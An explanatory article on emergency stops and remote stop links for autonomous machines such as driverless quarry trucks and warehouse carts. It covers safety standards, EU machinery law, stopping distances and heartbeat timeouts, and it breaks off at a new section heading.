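# Emergency stops and remote control in autonomous systems designed for minimal human oversight

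## Operator intervention and the aim of minimal oversight

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out its task, including its routine safety functions, without continuous human control. Examples include driverless trucks and taxis, and some aircraft, ships, warehouse robots and AI agents (programs that work through long computer tasks by themselves). People build these systems so that nobody has to attend to them all the time, but engineering standards, ethics guidelines and laws call for builders to keep a way for a person to stop the system or take control of it.

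Luck Stone uses driverless Caterpillar haul trucks of the 100-ton class at its Bull Run Quarry in Chantilly, Virginia. Caterpillar (2025) announced that the trucks had moved their first million tons for Luck Stone, and *Luck Stone, Caterpillar expand supply partnership* (Cassels, 2026) reported that driverless trucks will go to two more Luck Stone plants. A truck with Caterpillar's system responds to a call to the shovel, moves into position, drives to the dump point and reports for maintenance on its own. It also slows down or stops automatically when it detects an obstacle, according to Caterpillar's *Cat MineStar Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem*.

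Trucks like these still have a control that lets people stop them. Caterpillar described one in *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), its instructions for larger mining trucks that also take their assignments from MineStar software. Everyone who works in the trucks' area carries a handheld transmitter at all times. Pressing its stop button sends a radio signal to every driverless truck within about 300 metres, and the trucks immediately begin a controlled stop. The signal travels separately from the trucks' ordinary communications, so it works even when MineStar cannot reach a truck. Pressing reset ends the signal but does not release the trucks. Each truck waits for a "clear" message from every transmitter that stopped it, and then for a person at the MineStar controls to assign it a new task.

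### The terms

The worker with the transmitter is an *operator*, in the broad sense of anyone who can intervene in the system, on site or remotely. An *intervention* is an operator's act of stopping, redirecting or taking over a running system. *Oversight* is the watching, checking and deciding that people do while a system runs.

Caterpillar's button is an *emergency stop*, a control that halts a hazardous process as fast as is safe, overrides all other commands and keeps the process stopped until someone deliberately resets the control. It is also a *remote stop*, meaning that the stop command travels over a communication link. Many stops are only one of the two. A red button on the side of a machine is an emergency stop with no communication link, while an ordinary "halt" message from a control room is a remote stop that may not override any other command.

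*Latency* is the delay between an event or command at one end of a link and its arrival at the other. A *heartbeat signal* is a message repeated at fixed intervals so that the machine can detect a lost link when the messages stop arriving.

A remote operator can do more than stop a vehicle. In *remote driving*, the operator directly controls its steering, braking and speed. In *remote assistance*, the operator gives advice or permission, and the system keeps control of its own movement. After a stop or failure, a system should reach a *safe state*, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. For road vehicles, the usual term is "minimal risk condition". A truck that halts on a level haul road has probably reached a safe state, but stopping is not enough if the truck is just below a rock face that is about to collapse.

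Writers disagree about what "autonomous" means. Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper on robots for hazardous places, reserve the word for systems that make decisions. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that delays its round because someone is asleep is autonomous, but a thermostat, which only reacts to the temperature, is not. Other writers reserve the word for machines that learn. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find little agreement on any definition and point out that a machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others, such as a sentry gun that finds targets by itself but does not move or fire by itself. For questions about intervention, the useful measure is how much human attention each function needs while the system runs. A haul truck,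 for example, needs none for steering and a little for task assignments.

### Approving, supervising and being absent

People can oversee a running system in three ways, usually called *in*, *on* and *over* the loop. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts by default, and may step in. With people over the loop, nobody watches the system as it runs; they only set limits beforehand and perhaps read the records afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the weakness of each. Approval is the strongest control but the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping as the number of actions grows. Supervision depends on vigilance, which fades. Review from over the loop can cover any number of systems but finds harm to individuals late.

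Writers on autonomous weapons make almost the same distinctions. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reports a scheme by Amoroso and Tamburrini with three types of autonomy. Under "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event; under "supervised" autonomy, people monitor at all times and intervene when they must; and under "boxed" autonomy, a person sets the system's limits and then leaves it to work within them. For cars, the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels run from full human control at level 0 to levels 4 and 5, at which people at most monitor remotely.

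*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that Baum and Laux see a person in the loop and a person on the loop as differing in role, not in how much they are involved. A person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. On this account, oversight in the proper sense is the corrective role, so a clerk who signs off every order is doing part of the work rather than overseeing it.

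The distinction is useful, but it classifies people by how they can intervene in the process and doesn't account for whether they are watching. The quarry worker with a transmitter can override a truck, so they are on the loop, as a supervisor would be. But they may be repairing a pump with their back to the road, and so be little more attentive to the truck than someone who is absent.

### Why designers want little oversight

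Saving on wages is the obvious reason to aim for minimal oversight. In *Next stop quarrying on Caterpillar's autonomous & remote control journey* (Woodford, 2023), Karl Weiss, Caterpillar's chief technology officer, said the company began automating in the mining regions with the highest labour costs. He gave the lunch break as a simple example of the time a driverless truck saves. Some mining customers had publicly stated productivity gains of 30%, though Weiss did not yet know how long a quarry would take to earn back its investment. Labour cost is not the only reason to automate, since Caterpillar has also automated sites in Latin America where wages are lower. Some quarries cannot find enough drivers. But automation saves little labour if each truck needs a full-time watcher in place of its driver.

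People are also slow, and they tire. Herrmann (2026) notes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that the driver of an ordinary car judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Nobody can approve a machine's decisions one by one at that pace. Where approval is possible, it may not involve much thought. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little judgment, if any. Weiss said that many equipment operators perform less well as they tire over a full working day.

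Some work is dangerous enough that the aim is to have no people near it. Luckcuck and colleagues want designers to start by automating the tasks most likely to harm workers, even where that costs more. Caterpillar says that its driverless trucks had travelled more than 202 million kilometres by December 2022 without a single injury. That is the manufacturer's own count, and Woodford gives no comparable figure for trucks with drivers, but a truck with no driver clearly removes the risk of injury to one. Supervising the machines on site puts some people back at risk. Luckcuck and colleagues would allow people close to a robot only after a demonstration that it cannot harm them, even when it fails. A loaded haul truck is unlikely to pass that test, which is one reason to operate the stop control by radio.

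*Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026) reports 78 driverless trucks at Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, or about 57 per site. Weiss said that one person can run three to five semi-autonomous bulldozers from one seat. If one person could also supervise five trucks, Roy Hill would need 16 supervisors on every shift, about a fifth as many people as it would take to drive the fleet. Herrmann expects that people who live or work among many automated processes will likewise have neither the capacity nor the time to control each of them in detail.

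The same reasons could be used to argue against keeping a stop control at all. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct human control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in its performance. If people can trust the machine enough, the power to override it seems unnecessary. US agencies differed on whether humans need direct control. A 2012 Department of Defense directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while a later Department of Transportation policy document on self-driving vehicles dropped the assumption that a human must be in control. Firlej and Taeihagh attribute the difference to fear of losing control over life-and-death decisions with weapons, and hope for the benefits of removing the driver with vehicles.

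### Why guidelines ask for a way to intervene

In 2019 an expert group wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI for the European Commission. The guidelines set seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, and name three ways to provide it: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and a human in command, who decides when and how to use the system. Herrmann notes that, according to the guidelines, intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. The guidelines therefore require something weaker than human approval of every action, and anyone defending that requirement has to explain why good design and testing are not enough.

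Part of the explanation is that testing covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Luckcuck and colleagues observe that designers often choose autonomy for partly unknown settings, where nobody can make the plans beforehand. The ability to act without such plans makes an autonomous system useful, but it also makes the system's behaviour hard to check in advance. In Herrmann's example, the owner of a self-parking car sees that it is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. Every part of the car may be working perfectly, but its designers may not have considered trees.

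Other situations involve a fault in the system itself. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, give five ways in which an autonomous system can come to do harm, to which a quarry supplies ready illustrations:

- Its objective is wrong, incomplete or corrupted. A truck that scores points for tonnes moved, and for nothing else, has no reason to spare its brakes.
- It has learned a sub-optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that says which action to take in which state. The objective is sound, but the truck takes the bend too fast.
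- Its sensors are imperfect. Dust hides a parked van.
- Its actuators, the parts that move it, are imperfect. The truck decides to brake, correctly, and slides on a wet ramp.
- It is still learning while it works. Because its learning is incomplete, it tries out actions that nobody has found to be safe.

Unless someone can prove that a system will never act harmfully, Riedl and Harrison conclude, people may always have to keep a "human in the loop" who holds a kill switch and can shut the system down or take manual control. (Their human is *on* the loop in Baum and Laux's terms. The phrase has a tangled history: *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to weapons, where the person authorises action, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system.)

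The listed failures are good reason to expect that things will go wrong, but an emergency stop handles some of them better than others. It works well against a bad objective or a badly learned rule, because the operator does not share the machine's mistake. It works less well against a failed sensor if a remote operator sees the quarry only through the truck's cameras, because the dust then obscures the operator's view too. It may not work at all against a failed actuator such as the brakes, because the stop command acts through them. A backup is therefore less useful the more it depends on the same equipment as the system it backs up. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend keeping remote control as a backup, so that people can operate the system or make it safe when the autonomous software fails. They add that the link then becomes part of the system, and that designers must show it to be adequately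 safe too.

Another reason for operator intervention is moral responsibility. If a driverless truck kills someone and no person had enough control over it to answer for the death, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Meaningful human control* is meant to close this gap. Calvert adopts two conditions for such control from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. *Tracing* requires that at least one person can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons. EU legislators have taken up the general idea in the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight as a way of reducing risk.

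A stop control alone provides only limited human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a system that runs on its own and allows intervention only in emergencies fails the tracking condition. A cruder danger is that the operator exists mainly to take the blame. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

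The remaining reason to install a stop button is public acceptance. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that an autonomous robot will have to be acceptable to the people who work with it, and most people in a quarry would presumably prefer to work near a truck they can stop. But a button can reassure people even if it does not work, so their acceptance is not evidence that it protects them.

### Four conditions for a useful intervention

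Apart from reassurance, these arguments assume that the intervention succeeds. It does so only if four things happen:

1. The operator sees that something is wrong.
2. The operator acts in time.
3. The command reaches the machine.
4. The machine ends up safer than if the operator had left it alone.

Each can fail in the quarry. The worker may be standing behind a stockpile. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres a second, so if the worker takes two seconds to look up, understand and press the button, the truck travels 22 metres before the brakes begin to act. At 400 metres the transmitter is out of range. Since the signal stops every driverless truck within reach, it may also stop one in a worse place than the truck that caused the alarm.

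*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that anyone reviewing a system's actions needs evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in, and some way to change what happens next. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power, epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the operator's will, which the four conditions above do not mention because reluctance usually shows up as delay. Pressing Caterpillar's button stops every driverless truck nearby, and each truck then needs a new assignment from someone else. A worker who expects complaints about lost production may wait another few seconds to be sure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts willingness as part of an overseer's capacity to act, and the economic cost of an intervention and its damage to reputation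 as part of its feasibility. It also counts the harm that a wrong intervention can do, which is why the fourth condition should be listed separately.

A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the operator notices a real problem, *p*₂ the chance that an operator who has noticed acts in time, and *p*₃ the chance that the command then arrives. The expected benefit of having the control, when a problem occurs, is

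*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × (expected harm if the machine runs on − expected harm if it stops).

With each chance at 0.9, which is generous, the stop takes effect 73% of the time. If nobody is assigned to watch and *p*₁ drops to 0.1, that falls to 8%, and a flawless radio link would raise it only to 9%. The numbers are invented, but because the chances are multiplied, better buttons and radios do little good while attention is the weak term. The bracket can also be negative. When stopping is more dangerous than carrying on, an alert operator with an excellent link does more damage than an inattentive one.

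The formula leaves out the drawbacks of pressing the stop button when nothing is wrong, which suspicious operators often do. Herrmann, following earlier work on trust in automation, calls their error under-trust. It adds needless checking and makes the people and machines perform worse as a whole. Over-trust, the opposite error, puts equipment and lives at risk.

### A control, and someone ready to use it

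Requiring a system to have a stop control imposes a very different burden from requiring somebody to be ready to use it. People who say that human intervention conflicts with autonomy often fail to distinguish these requirements.

The stop control requires little attention. Caterpillar's arrangement calls for transmitters, receivers, charged batteries, tests and the occasional needless halt, but the worker who carries the transmitter goes on with another job. A mine can therefore give everyone on the ground a stop button without employing anyone to watch the trucks. A designer might still object to the false stops or doubt that halting is always safe, but these objections have little to do with minimal oversight.

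Staying ready to intervene is demanding, because the operator has to keep track of what the machine is doing through long periods when nothing happens. Improving the machine lengthens those periods. Herrmann says that if people had to step in routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system, and the "intervenability" he recommends treats intervention as an exception. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the operator of a good system spends nearly all of a shift waiting, and vigilance fades during that kind of work.

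An autonomous system can monitor itself and call a person when it needs one, but this works only for failures it can detect. A truck that loses a sensor can report the loss. Other causes in Riedl and Harrison's list are harder to catch this way. A truck with the wrong objective detects no fault, because it is doing well by its own measure, and a truck whose sensors misread the road may not detect one either. Outside observers were supposed to be indispensable in these cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes a related difficulty with AI agents, which is that monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. It recommends allocating attention according to the stakes, with approval for the most serious decisions, monitoring for ordinary running and periodic review of the whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* would also restrict what a system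 can do without further authorisation, so that fewer decisions need a person. Both proposals still require some human attention.

The quarry avoids the problem in a way that few other places can, because the people who hold the stop buttons are the people the trucks might hit. They have a strong reason to watch the trucks and are often close enough to see them. A pedestrian crossing a city street carries no transmitter that can stop a driverless taxi, and an AI agent that works through a company's files overnight has no one nearby. In such settings a stop control can require as little attention as it does in the quarry, but whether anyone presses it depends on whether someone has paid an operator to watch.

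## How an emergency stop works

The simplest emergency stop is a red button on the machine, so it needs no radio. Factory robots, conveyor belts and driverless warehouse carts have buttons like this.

### One press of the button

Suppose a worker walking beside a cart sees it heading for a colleague on a ladder and hits the emergency stop button on the cart's side.

1. A contact behind the button opens. While the cart runs, a small current flows through this contact, and the press interrupts it.
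2. The safety circuit trips. It contains a relay, an electrically operated switch that stays closed only as long as the current flows.
3. The relay cuts the power to the motor, or else it makes the motor brake and cuts the power a moment later. On many carts a spring then clamps the brake, because electricity was holding the brake open.
4. The button stays down after the worker lets go, so the stop command continues.
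5. When the danger has passed, a person resets the button by twisting it or pulling it out. The contact closes again, but the cart does not move.
6. Someone restarts the cart with a different control.

The cart runs only while current flows through the button's circuit, and pressing the button interrupts that current. A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts it, so these faults stop the cart instead of disabling the button unnoticed. This matters because nobody may touch the button for months. Some faults still stay hidden. If the contact welds itself shut, for example, the current keeps flowing even when the worker presses the button. Designers therefore often fit two contacts on separate wires, either of which can stop the cart.

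The latch in step 4 lets the worker leave the button and help the colleague down. The separate restart in step 6 protects people who are out of sight, because someone who finds a button pressed in may not know why, or that a mechanic is now lying under the cart. *Safety of machinery* (2006), the revised emergency-stop standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists resetting among its main changes. Caterpillar's quarry transmitters work similarly, since pressing reset does not set the trucks moving.

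### Why the circuit bypasses the task software

Cutting the power works regardless of what the cart's steering program is doing. A cheaper design would send the button's signal to that program and have it stop the motor, but people press the button when the cart is misbehaving, and the program is a likely cause. It may have frozen, or its map may not show the ladder.

A separate circuit is also much easier to check. An engineer can list nearly every way a button, a few wires and a relay might fail and test each one, which nobody can do for a navigation program, especially one that is regularly updated. Separation also lets the owner update the navigation without having to prove again that the button works.

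Industrial robots have this separation too. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency stops reach the controller through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols. A sensor that detects people can use the same kind of input to trigger a *protective stop*, which needs no human action. The stop can rely on software, as a safety protocol does, provided it does not depend on the program whose mistakes it is meant to interrupt. The button and the program still use the same brakes, so neither can reliably stop the robot if a brake is worn.

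### The three stop categories

Step 3 allowed two ways of stopping the motor. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three, which it calls stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Suitable as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
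| 2 | The machine brakes under control, and the power stays on | No |

A category 2 stop is convenient in ordinary work. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how the company's robot arms stay on their planned path as they slow down and keep motor power on after they stop. But a single fault could then move the arm again, possibly while someone's hand is in the way. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 in cases of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. ABB's inputs for emergency and protective stops offer only categories 0 and 1.

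Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, bases the choice between categories 0 and 1 on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Category 0 works well on a cart with a strong spring brake. On a machine that coasts, it can take longer than category 1, because a motor without power cannot help with the braking. A heavy saw blade, for example, may spin for a long time after the power goes off, whereas a powered motor could slow it in a few seconds.

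The weakness of category 1 is that the motor's electronics must keep working until the machine has stopped. Suppliers describe the final power cut differently. According to wenglor, it comes after a time delay, while according to *stop and emergency stop function*, from the motor-drive maker Kollmorgen, it comes when the shutdown is complete. If the braking fails, a timer would still cut the power, but a circuit that waits for the cart to stand still would wait indefinitely.

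### The rules of ISO 13850

IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function whatever energy drives the machine, so it applies to a hydraulic press as well as an electric cart. Its main rules match the six steps above. One person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The function must be available at all times and take priority over every other function. The stop must last until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

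ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) also covers the *span of control*, the group of machines that a particular button stops. If a warehouse has 40 carts, a worker who hits a button on the wall needs to know whether all 40 will halt or only those in that aisle. The standard addresses accidental pressing, which designers can reduce with a collar around the button, though a collar that is too deep will hinder someone in a hurry. It allows wires and ropes in place of buttons, so that a worker anywhere along a conveyor can pull a cord. It also covers portable and cableless control stations, which bring a new danger because a handheld station with a flat battery can look exactly like a working one.

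ISO 13850 is a general standard, and more specific ones can replace parts of it. Under the 2006 edition, if a machine was built to a standard for its type, that standard took precedence wherever the two differed. The design of a cart's emergency stop may therefore also depend on rules for driverless industrial trucks.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will make much of this compulsory from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction five days after publication changed it, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* records. An amendment in July 2026 changed neither the date nor the emergency-stop rules. The Regulation covers factory robots and warehouse carts, but not aircraft, seagoing ships or motor vehicles that fall under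 the EU's separate vehicle-approval law.

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III requires every machine to have an ordinary stop control that brings it safely to a complete halt, takes priority over the start controls and cuts the power once the machine has stopped. If the work requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor and maintain its standstill. If several machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all the related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a chute that drops boxes onto a stopped cart.

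Subsection 1.2.4.3 covers emergency stops. The control must be easy to identify, see and reach, and it must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also start or permit protective movements. For example, a pair of rollers might have to reverse to release a trapped sleeve.

An emergency stop device must also latch, so that the stop command lasts until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The button must not lock in the pressed position without having triggered a stop, because a worker could then see a pressed button and reach into a machine that was still live.

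The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. The mode selected on a machine normally overrides all the others, but it must not override the emergency stop. A self-driving cart must therefore respond to the button just as it would under manual control.

The Regulation treats emergency stops differently from routine stops. A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, so a cart that halts for a pedestrian can drive on by itself once the way is clear. After an emergency stop, someone has to come and release the button. This is a sensible precaution, but where staff are few, an accidental press at night can put a cart out of action until the morning shift.

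Two kinds of machine are exempt from the duty to fit an emergency stop. The first is portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. The second is machines on which the device would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires. For example, if a machine's ordinary stop control already halts it as fast as its brakes allow, a second button wired to the same brakes may add nothing. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, already included this exception. A machine that becomes more dangerous when it halts is a harder case.

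The last sentence of 1.2.4.3, the most important for autonomous systems, requires emergency stops to be a backup to other safeguards "and not a substitute for them". The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, uses the trade's term for such a backup, a "complementary protective measure". Manufacturers must first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. For a cart, that could mean a low top speed and rounded edges, followed by a scanner that detects people, which the manufacturer cannot leave out just because the cart has an emergency stop.

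### How far the machine travels before it stops

That rule exists partly because the cart needs distance to stop. Let *v* be the cart's speed, *t* the delay between the danger appearing and the brakes beginning to act, and *a* the rate at which the cart then slows.

During the delay the cart carries on at full speed and covers a distance of *vt*. Braking to a standstill then takes *v*/*a* seconds. Since the speed falls steadily from *v* to zero, the average speed while braking is *v*/2, and the cart covers (*v*/2) × (*v*/*a*), or *v*²/2*a*. The total stopping distance is therefore

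*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

Take a cart moving at 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, which slows by 1 metre per second every second. Suppose that the worker needs one second to notice the danger and hit the button, and that the circuit and brakes need another tenth of a second to respond. Then

*d* = 2 × 1.1 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 metres.

More than half of this distance comes from the delay. The cart travels 2.2 metres before the brakes act, so it would still travel that far even if they stopped it instantly, and such a sudden stop would throw the boxes off the front. One second is also a quick response for a person, and assumes that the worker is already looking at the cart with the button within reach. If the worker first has to walk for two seconds to reach the button, the cart travels another 4 metres.

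Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres ahead. If the button is the only protection, the cart is still moving at about 1.5 metres per second when it reaches them. If a scanner detects the person and the same brakes begin to act within 0.2 seconds, the cart travels 0.4 metres before braking and 2.0 metres while braking, so it stops with 60 centimetres to spare. To stop within 3 metres using the button alone, the cart would have to be limited to just under 1.6 metres per second at all times.

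Higher speed makes the problem worse because braking distance grows with the square of *v*. At 4 metres per second, the same cart needs 12.4 metres to stop. The quarry truck in the earlier example, which covered 22 metres before its brakes began to act, would need another 31 metres to stop if it slowed by 2 metres per second every second.

A stop button mounted on a moving machine is also hardest to use for the person in the most danger. Someone standing in front of the cart can reach the button only when the cart is about 70 centimetres away, and at 2 metres per second the cart covers that distance in about a third of a second. The button is more useful to someone walking alongside, or to a worker who sees the cart pushing against a shelf.

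Engineers face a similar problem with stationary machines that people approach. They must place a safeguard, such as a light beam, far enough from a blade that the blade stops before a hand can reach it. The European standard for these distances is EN ISO 13855, and its latest revision has a new formula for the minimum distance, according to IBF Solutions. Sometimes no practical distance is long enough. If someone could open a guard and reach the danger before it ends, the Machinery Regulation requires a lock that keeps the guard closed until the risk of injury is over.

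A scanner may miss a glass door or a person lying on the floor, so a nearby stop button is a valuable backup to automatic detection. The rules for detectors that use AI are also still incomplete. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives vision systems that detect people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union will add requirements for high-risk AI of this kind to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For more than a year before then, the law will have more specific requirements for emergency stop buttons than for AI that detects people.

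### Who is there to press it

Both the law and the standards assume that somebody is close to the machine. In a note on the 2006 directive, the European Commission (2015) explained that the control must be visible and quick to reach because an emergency may call for a "split-second" reaction. Its placement depends on the size and layout of the machine, the number of operators, the danger zones, and where people operate and maintain the machine. Most of these factors concern where people will be, which a designer can determine for a packing line with six workers but not for a warehouse that runs all night without staff.

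Hiring someone to watch the carts would be a poor solution. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, and the principles they must take into account include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A cart that was safe only because a guard watched it for eight hours would go against that principle and use the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. Manufacturers therefore have to make the cart acceptably safe without a watcher.

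A cart in an unattended warehouse still needs an emergency stop button, because cleaners, mechanics and lost delivery drivers sometimes come in and the cart could injure them. The button requires no one's attention while they are away. It protects them only if they can reach it and recognise it, which is a good reason to make all such buttons look alike.

The button is no use when nobody is in the building to press it. The delay *t* in the formula becomes the time until somebody arrives, and in ten minutes a cart moving at 2 metres per second can travel 1.2 kilometres. There may be no one for it to hit, but it can still wreck the stock, or damage its own battery and start a fire. The cart's own safety functions may catch some of these failures. For the rest, the stop command has to come from elsewhere, over a link that adds its own delay and can fail when it is needed.

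## Stopping a machine over a wireless link

The simplest remote stop is a transmitter that sends a "stop" message when someone presses its button. But if the transmitter's battery is flat, or a rock face blocks the signal, the machine receives nothing and keeps going. People may not notice that the stop doesn't work until they need it.

Cutting the wire to a wired stop button stops the machine, just as pressing the button does. Radio engineers get the same effect with a heartbeat signal. The transmitter keeps sending "run" messages, and the machine stops when they no longer arrive. The *timeout* is how long the machine waits for a message before it stops.

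### Stopping on silence

Suppose that a driverless quarry truck has an operator in a control room.

1. Ten times a second, the control room sends the truck a short message. It contains the word "run", the truck's identity number, the time of sending and a code that proves who sent it.
2. A receiver on the truck checks the message, and discards it if it is damaged, out of date, meant for another truck or from an unknown sender.
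3. Each valid message restarts a timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the receiver opens a safety circuit like the one behind a stop button, and the truck brakes to a halt.
5. The truck stays there until the link works again and someone releases it.

When the operator presses the stop button, the message changes from "run" to "stop". On a good link, the truck starts to brake about a tenth of a second later. If the link is dead, the truck receives neither the "stop" message nor any more "run" messages, so the timer soon runs out and the truck brakes. The link can therefore delay a stop by no more than the timeout.

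Small robots use the same principle. According to *Emergency stop controller*, a page from the robot maker Avular's manual, the robot will not drive unless the stop transmitter is communicating with it, so a flat transmitter battery halts the robot. The drawback is that someone then has to find out why it halted. A solid red light on Avular's transmitter can mean either that a person pressed the button on another transmitter or that the link has failed.

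A message can also arrive too late to be useful. Holmes Safety Association (2023) describes a driverless loader in an underground mine that shuts down if its monitored link is "lost or lagging". A "run" message that has spent two seconds in a queue shows only that the operator was content to let the machine run two seconds ago, so the message needs a timestamp from when it was sent.

In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat describe a systematic way to look for such faults, which applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "incorrect" to each exchange in a system. Their example is a quarry where driverless carriers take crushed rock from one crusher to another, while people operate the loader and the excavator. Each carrier depends heavily on the wireless network and on correct commands from a central control system. On a stop link, the timer is used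 to detect missing messages, the time of sending to detect late ones, and the sender's code to detect false ones.

The receiver can fail too. If its timer froze, the truck would keep running after losing the link. FORT Robotics' *Vehicle Safety Controller Hardware Manual* (2021) describes a receiver with dedicated hardware to monitor the link and two controllers that repeatedly test themselves and each other. Like the two contacts behind a wired button, this design is meant to keep one hidden fault from disabling the stop.

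Some buyers now ask for these features by name. For example, a tender on BidNet Direct for a self-driving vehicle required a wireless emergency stop "with heartbeat monitoring", but left the designer to choose the timeout.

### How long to wait

A short timeout stops the truck quickly when the link fails, but it also stops the truck when nothing is wrong except a few lost messages. Let *r* be the number of messages per second, *p* the chance of losing any one of them, and *n* the number of consecutive misses that triggers a stop. If each loss is independent of the others, the chance that *n* particular messages in a row all go missing is *pⁿ*. There are 3,600*r* messages in an hour, so the number of false stops per machine-hour is about

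3,600 × *r* × *pⁿ*.

The truck waits *n*/*r* seconds before it brakes. With ten messages a second and a 1% loss, the choices look like this:

| Misses before a stop | Wait | Travel during the wait at 10 m/s | False stops per machine-hour | False stops per hour, 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 2 m | 3.6 | 360 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 3 m | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 4 m | 0.00036 | 0.036 |
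| 5 | 0.5 s | 5 m | 0.0000036 | 0.00036 |

Stopping after three misses looks acceptable for one truck, which would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. But a fleet of 100 would have 3.6 false stops an hour. If each one took somebody ten minutes to check and clear, they would take up 36 minutes of every hour, so a system designed for minimal oversight would need more than half of one person's working time just to deal with false stops.

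Waiting for five misses would cut false stops to about one every 2,800 hours across the whole fleet, or one in almost four months of continuous running. It would also add another 0.2 seconds of delay, which lengthens the stopping distance by 2 metres at 10 metres per second.

Those 2 metres matter only if the link fails at about the moment someone needs to stop the truck, because on a working link the "stop" message arrives long before the timer runs out. This is a good argument for a longer timeout if link failures and emergencies are unrelated. But a single accident can cause both, for example if the truck slides off the road into a radio mast or catches fire near its own antenna.

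The table also understates the problem, because real losses are rarely independent. If a stockpile blocks one message to a truck, the truck is still behind it when the next message is sent a tenth of a second later. If the average loss stays at 1% but each lost message has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the truck still loses 360 messages an hour, but now in about 180 runs with an average length of two. A quarter of these runs reach three misses, which causes 45 false stops per machine-hour instead of 0.036. One run in sixteen reaches five misses, so even the five-miss threshold gives 11 false stops an hour.

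Sending messages more often doesn't solve this. According to the formula, sending 20 messages a second with a limit of six misses would keep the wait at 0.3 seconds and make false stops almost impossible, but the stockpile blocks six messages in a row as easily as three. Letting the truck keep driving through a long gap doesn't work either. If a rock face blocks the signal for ten seconds, the truck travels 100 metres with no working remote stop.

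These figures are invented, but they show that a designer cannot set a timeout from the average loss rate alone. The designer also has to measure how long the gaps last and where on the site they occur. A second radio path helps if it uses a different mast, because one obstacle is then less likely to block both. The truck could also slow down on stretches with poor coverage and use a longer timeout there, since at 5 metres per second it takes twice as long to cover the same distance.

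A failed radio mast can stop many machines at once. Cisco, which sells networks to mines, warns that a broken link will engage a vehicle's emergency stop, which can have a "daisy-chain effect". A truck that stops on a single-lane ramp also blocks every truck behind it, even those with a good signal.

### When the link returns

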